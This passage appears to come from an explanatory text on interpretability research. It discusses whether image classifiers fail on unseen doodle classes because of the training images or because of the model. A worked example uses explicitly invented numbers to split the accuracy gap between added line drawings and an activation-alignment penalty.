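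The models between these extremes may be more useful. Kempf and colleagues trained models with some of the missing doodles added, in amounts equal to 5, 10, 15, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the test set. Measuring circuits in these models would show whether the first few doodles connect doodled lions to the photograph circuits or start a separate circuit. If a few doodles are enough to connect them, the photograph circuits must be able to process at least some doodles, which would favour a model-side explanation.

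### A worked example

Suppose researchers combine (a) and (b), keeping the total number of training images fixed. In some runs, they add careful human line drawings of the 15 test classes, and in some, they add a penalty that brings together the activations for photographs and doodles of each seen class. They measure sharing with a class-specific score, such as the Circuit Alignment Score from Banerjee and colleagues. All numbers here are invented.

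| Line drawings | Penalty | Sharing | Accuracy on unseen doodle classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | 2% |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 12% |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 27% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 37% |

The penalty raises sharing by 0.10 and accuracy by 10 points, with or without the drawings. If the penalty affects accuracy only through sharing, each extra 0.01 of sharing raises accuracy by one point, so $\beta$ is 100.

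The drawings raise sharing by 0.15, which should raise accuracy by 15 points. Accuracy rises by 25 points, so the other 10 come from the direct effect of the images. If the upper-bound model reaches 52%, the original gap is 50 points. The penalty closes 10 of those points and the drawings close 25, leaving 15 that neither closes. In this outcome, both the images and the model contribute to the failure.

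If accuracy depended only on the images, the penalty might raise sharing, but accuracy would stay at 2% without the drawings in the training data and 27% with them. If accuracy depended only on the model, the penalty might raise it to 37% with or without the drawings.

The calculation assumes that the penalty affects accuracy only through sharing between domains, but the penalty could also help by making training more stable. To test this, the researchers could apply an equally strong penalty to pairs of photographs of the same class, which wouldn't connect photographs with doodles. They should also repeat the experiment with different unseen classes, because one or two lucky classes out of 15 could produce the penalty's whole effect. DomainNet's 345 classes would provide 23 separate sets of 15.

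The two causes might also depend on each other. Suppose the baseline is 2%, the penalty alone gives 4%, the drawings alone give 6%, and both together give 37%. Of the 35 points gained, 2 come from the penalty alone, 4 from the drawings alone, and 29 appear only with both. The failure then couldn't be meaningfully divided into a percentage from the images and a percentage from the model.
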